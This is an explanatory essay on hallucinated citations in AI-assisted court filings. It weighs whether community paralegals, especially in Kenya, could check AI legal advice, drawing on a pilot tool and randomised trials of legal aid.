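Court records are the best evidence of what happens when nobody checks AI legal advice. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, such as a citation to a case that doesn't exist. The database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

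The consequences for people without lawyers range from nothing to losing the case. A late April 2026 copy of Charlotin's database has 29 entries for self-represented people dated 3 to 22 April:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Warning or reprimand | 13 |
| No sanction recorded | 8 |
| Order to explain the filing | 2 |
| Document struck out, fine, or both | 4 |
| Case dismissed | 2 |

One of the dismissed cases challenged a decision by Oregon's utility regulator. The court dismissed it because the filing cited invented cases. Three weeks of entries are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the outcomes don't show whether people who received only a warning later lost because their argument had no real support.

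The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models, and thinks there are not that many cases overall. But the database includes only mistakes that a court noticed and wrote about, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out. It misses people who never reached court because a chatbot gave them the wrong deadline or told them they had no claim. It also doesn't record whether people live in rural areas, so the rural share is unknown.

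An invented case is one of the easiest legal mistakes to catch. Anyone can paste the citation into a free tool run by the Free Law Project, the nonprofit Hicks writes for, and see whether the case exists. A librarian could do this without advising anyone on their rights. It takes careful reading to spot a real case that doesn't support the argument, and finding out whether a later court has overturned it usually requires a paid service.

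Hicks also describes recent tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice these mistakes. If better models mainly stop inventing cases, the mistakes that remain will be harder for a non-lawyer to catch. A justice worker could still help by checking the facts, for example by reading the tenancy agreement, finding the date on the eviction notice, and asking whether the tenant has already paid the rent.

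### Community paralegals in Kenya

Kenya has far more experience with non-lawyer helpers than Alaska. Community paralegals there are local people with basic legal training who explain the law, settle disputes and help people deal with officials. Unlike most paralegals in the United States, they are not lawyers' assistants. *Kenya's Community-Based Paralegals* (Maru and Gauri, 2018) traces the practice to Kituo Cha Sheria, a legal aid organisation founded in 1973. Its volunteer lawyers couldn't keep up with demand, so it began training respected community members to help. By the time of the study, more than thirty organisations used paralegals. Namati, a group that supports community paralegals, includes Kenya among the countries that formally recognise them.

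Formal courts handle 4% of disputes in Kenya, while chiefs and traditional elders handle 67%, according to a household survey cited by Maru and Gauri. Legally correct advice may therefore be of little use unless someone can persuade a chief or elder to accept it.

Much of a paralegal's work also requires more than legal knowledge. Maru and Gauri include the account of Michael, a paralegal in Korogocho, a Nairobi slum. After police shot a child there, officers refused to collect the body. Michael called the station commander, who dismissed him as untrained. He kept calling, and when the police came the next day, he calmed the crowd and then went with the officers to make sure they recorded the case. An AI system might have helped him explain the officers' duties, but it couldn't have been there to calm the crowd.

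### An AI tool for paralegals and chiefs

A pilot in Kenya will give AI support to non-lawyer legal helpers. J-PAL lists it in *Building Institutions in Your Pocket* among the projects from its winter 2026 funding round. The researchers, Felix Hasselblad and Matteo Pianella, are working with the Swedish legal technology company Legora and local legal aid and paralegal organisations to adapt an existing tool for land and property disputes.

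They mainly want to find out whether AI can complement existing justice institutions and improve dispute outcomes. They plan to examine legal knowledge, document quality, whether people follow the right procedures, the cost of resolving a dispute and how fair people consider the process. The project is still a pilot and has no published results.

The tool has to reflect both Kenyan statutes and customary practice, which can conflict. Suppose local custom gives a dead man's land to his brothers, while statute gives his widow a claim to it. The elders may ignore the tool's advice if it cites only the statute, but if it presents the custom as settled law, the widow may give up land that a court would let her keep.

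Developers can put the current statutes in a document collection and ask lawyers to approve it. Custom is harder to vet, because it may be unwritten and may differ between neighbouring communities. A chief or elder may know it best but may be related to the brothers. Maru and Gauri warn that local elites can manipulate customary systems at the expense of poor and marginalised people. Pesticide dealers present a similar problem, because their local knowledge is useful but they gain from the farmer's decision.

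One solution would be to check custom and statute separately. Elders could describe the custom, preferably with women from the community present, while a paralegal confirms the statute with a lawyer. The tool could then show both rules and clearly mark where they conflict. It should also show the widow how to take the dispute to court if she disagrees with the chief's decision. Testing such a tool would require more than asking people whether the process was fair, since the brothers might be satisfied with an outcome that deprived her of her land.

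### Trials of legal help without AI

A randomised study in Tanzania suggests that teaching people the law may not change what happens to their land. *Filling the legal void?* (Mueller, Billings and colleagues, 2018) evaluated a one-year programme of free legal aid and education in randomly chosen communities. Women there had more contact with legal services and learned more about land rules, but their attitudes did not change and their position in land matters did not improve.

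*Exploring impacts of community-based legal aid*, which covers a year-long programme in north-western Tanzania, surveyed 1,219 women in 139 villages and likewise found little change in relations between men and women within households. As with the FarmerChat trial in Kenya, an average across everyone could hide gains for the few who needed the service, here the women who had a dispute during the year.

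More intensive legal help has had clearer effects. In *Does Legal Representation Increase Investment?*, Aberra and Chemin (2019) offered people in rural Kenya a free lawyer for two years. The offer made their property rights more secure and increased their access to credit and their farm production, even though some cases were still unresolved at the end. The comparison with Tanzania is rough, because the countries and the people differed as well as the service. But a lawyer can pursue a case for a client, while a woman who has only learned her rights still has to confront her relatives or the chief. A paralegal who corrects an AI answer may also need to help the client act on the correction.

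No trial has yet shown that paralegals or other non-lawyer helpers improve AI legal advice. Even a full trial of the Kenyan tool might not test whether they do, because comparing paralegals who have the tool with paralegals who don't would only measure what the AI adds to their work.

A direct test would randomly assign people with similar disputes to use the tool alone or with a paralegal. Lawyers who didn't know which group a person was in could review the advice and documents. The disputes might take years to resolve, but within weeks the lawyers could tell whether a claim described the right piece of land, relied on a real law and met the deadline.
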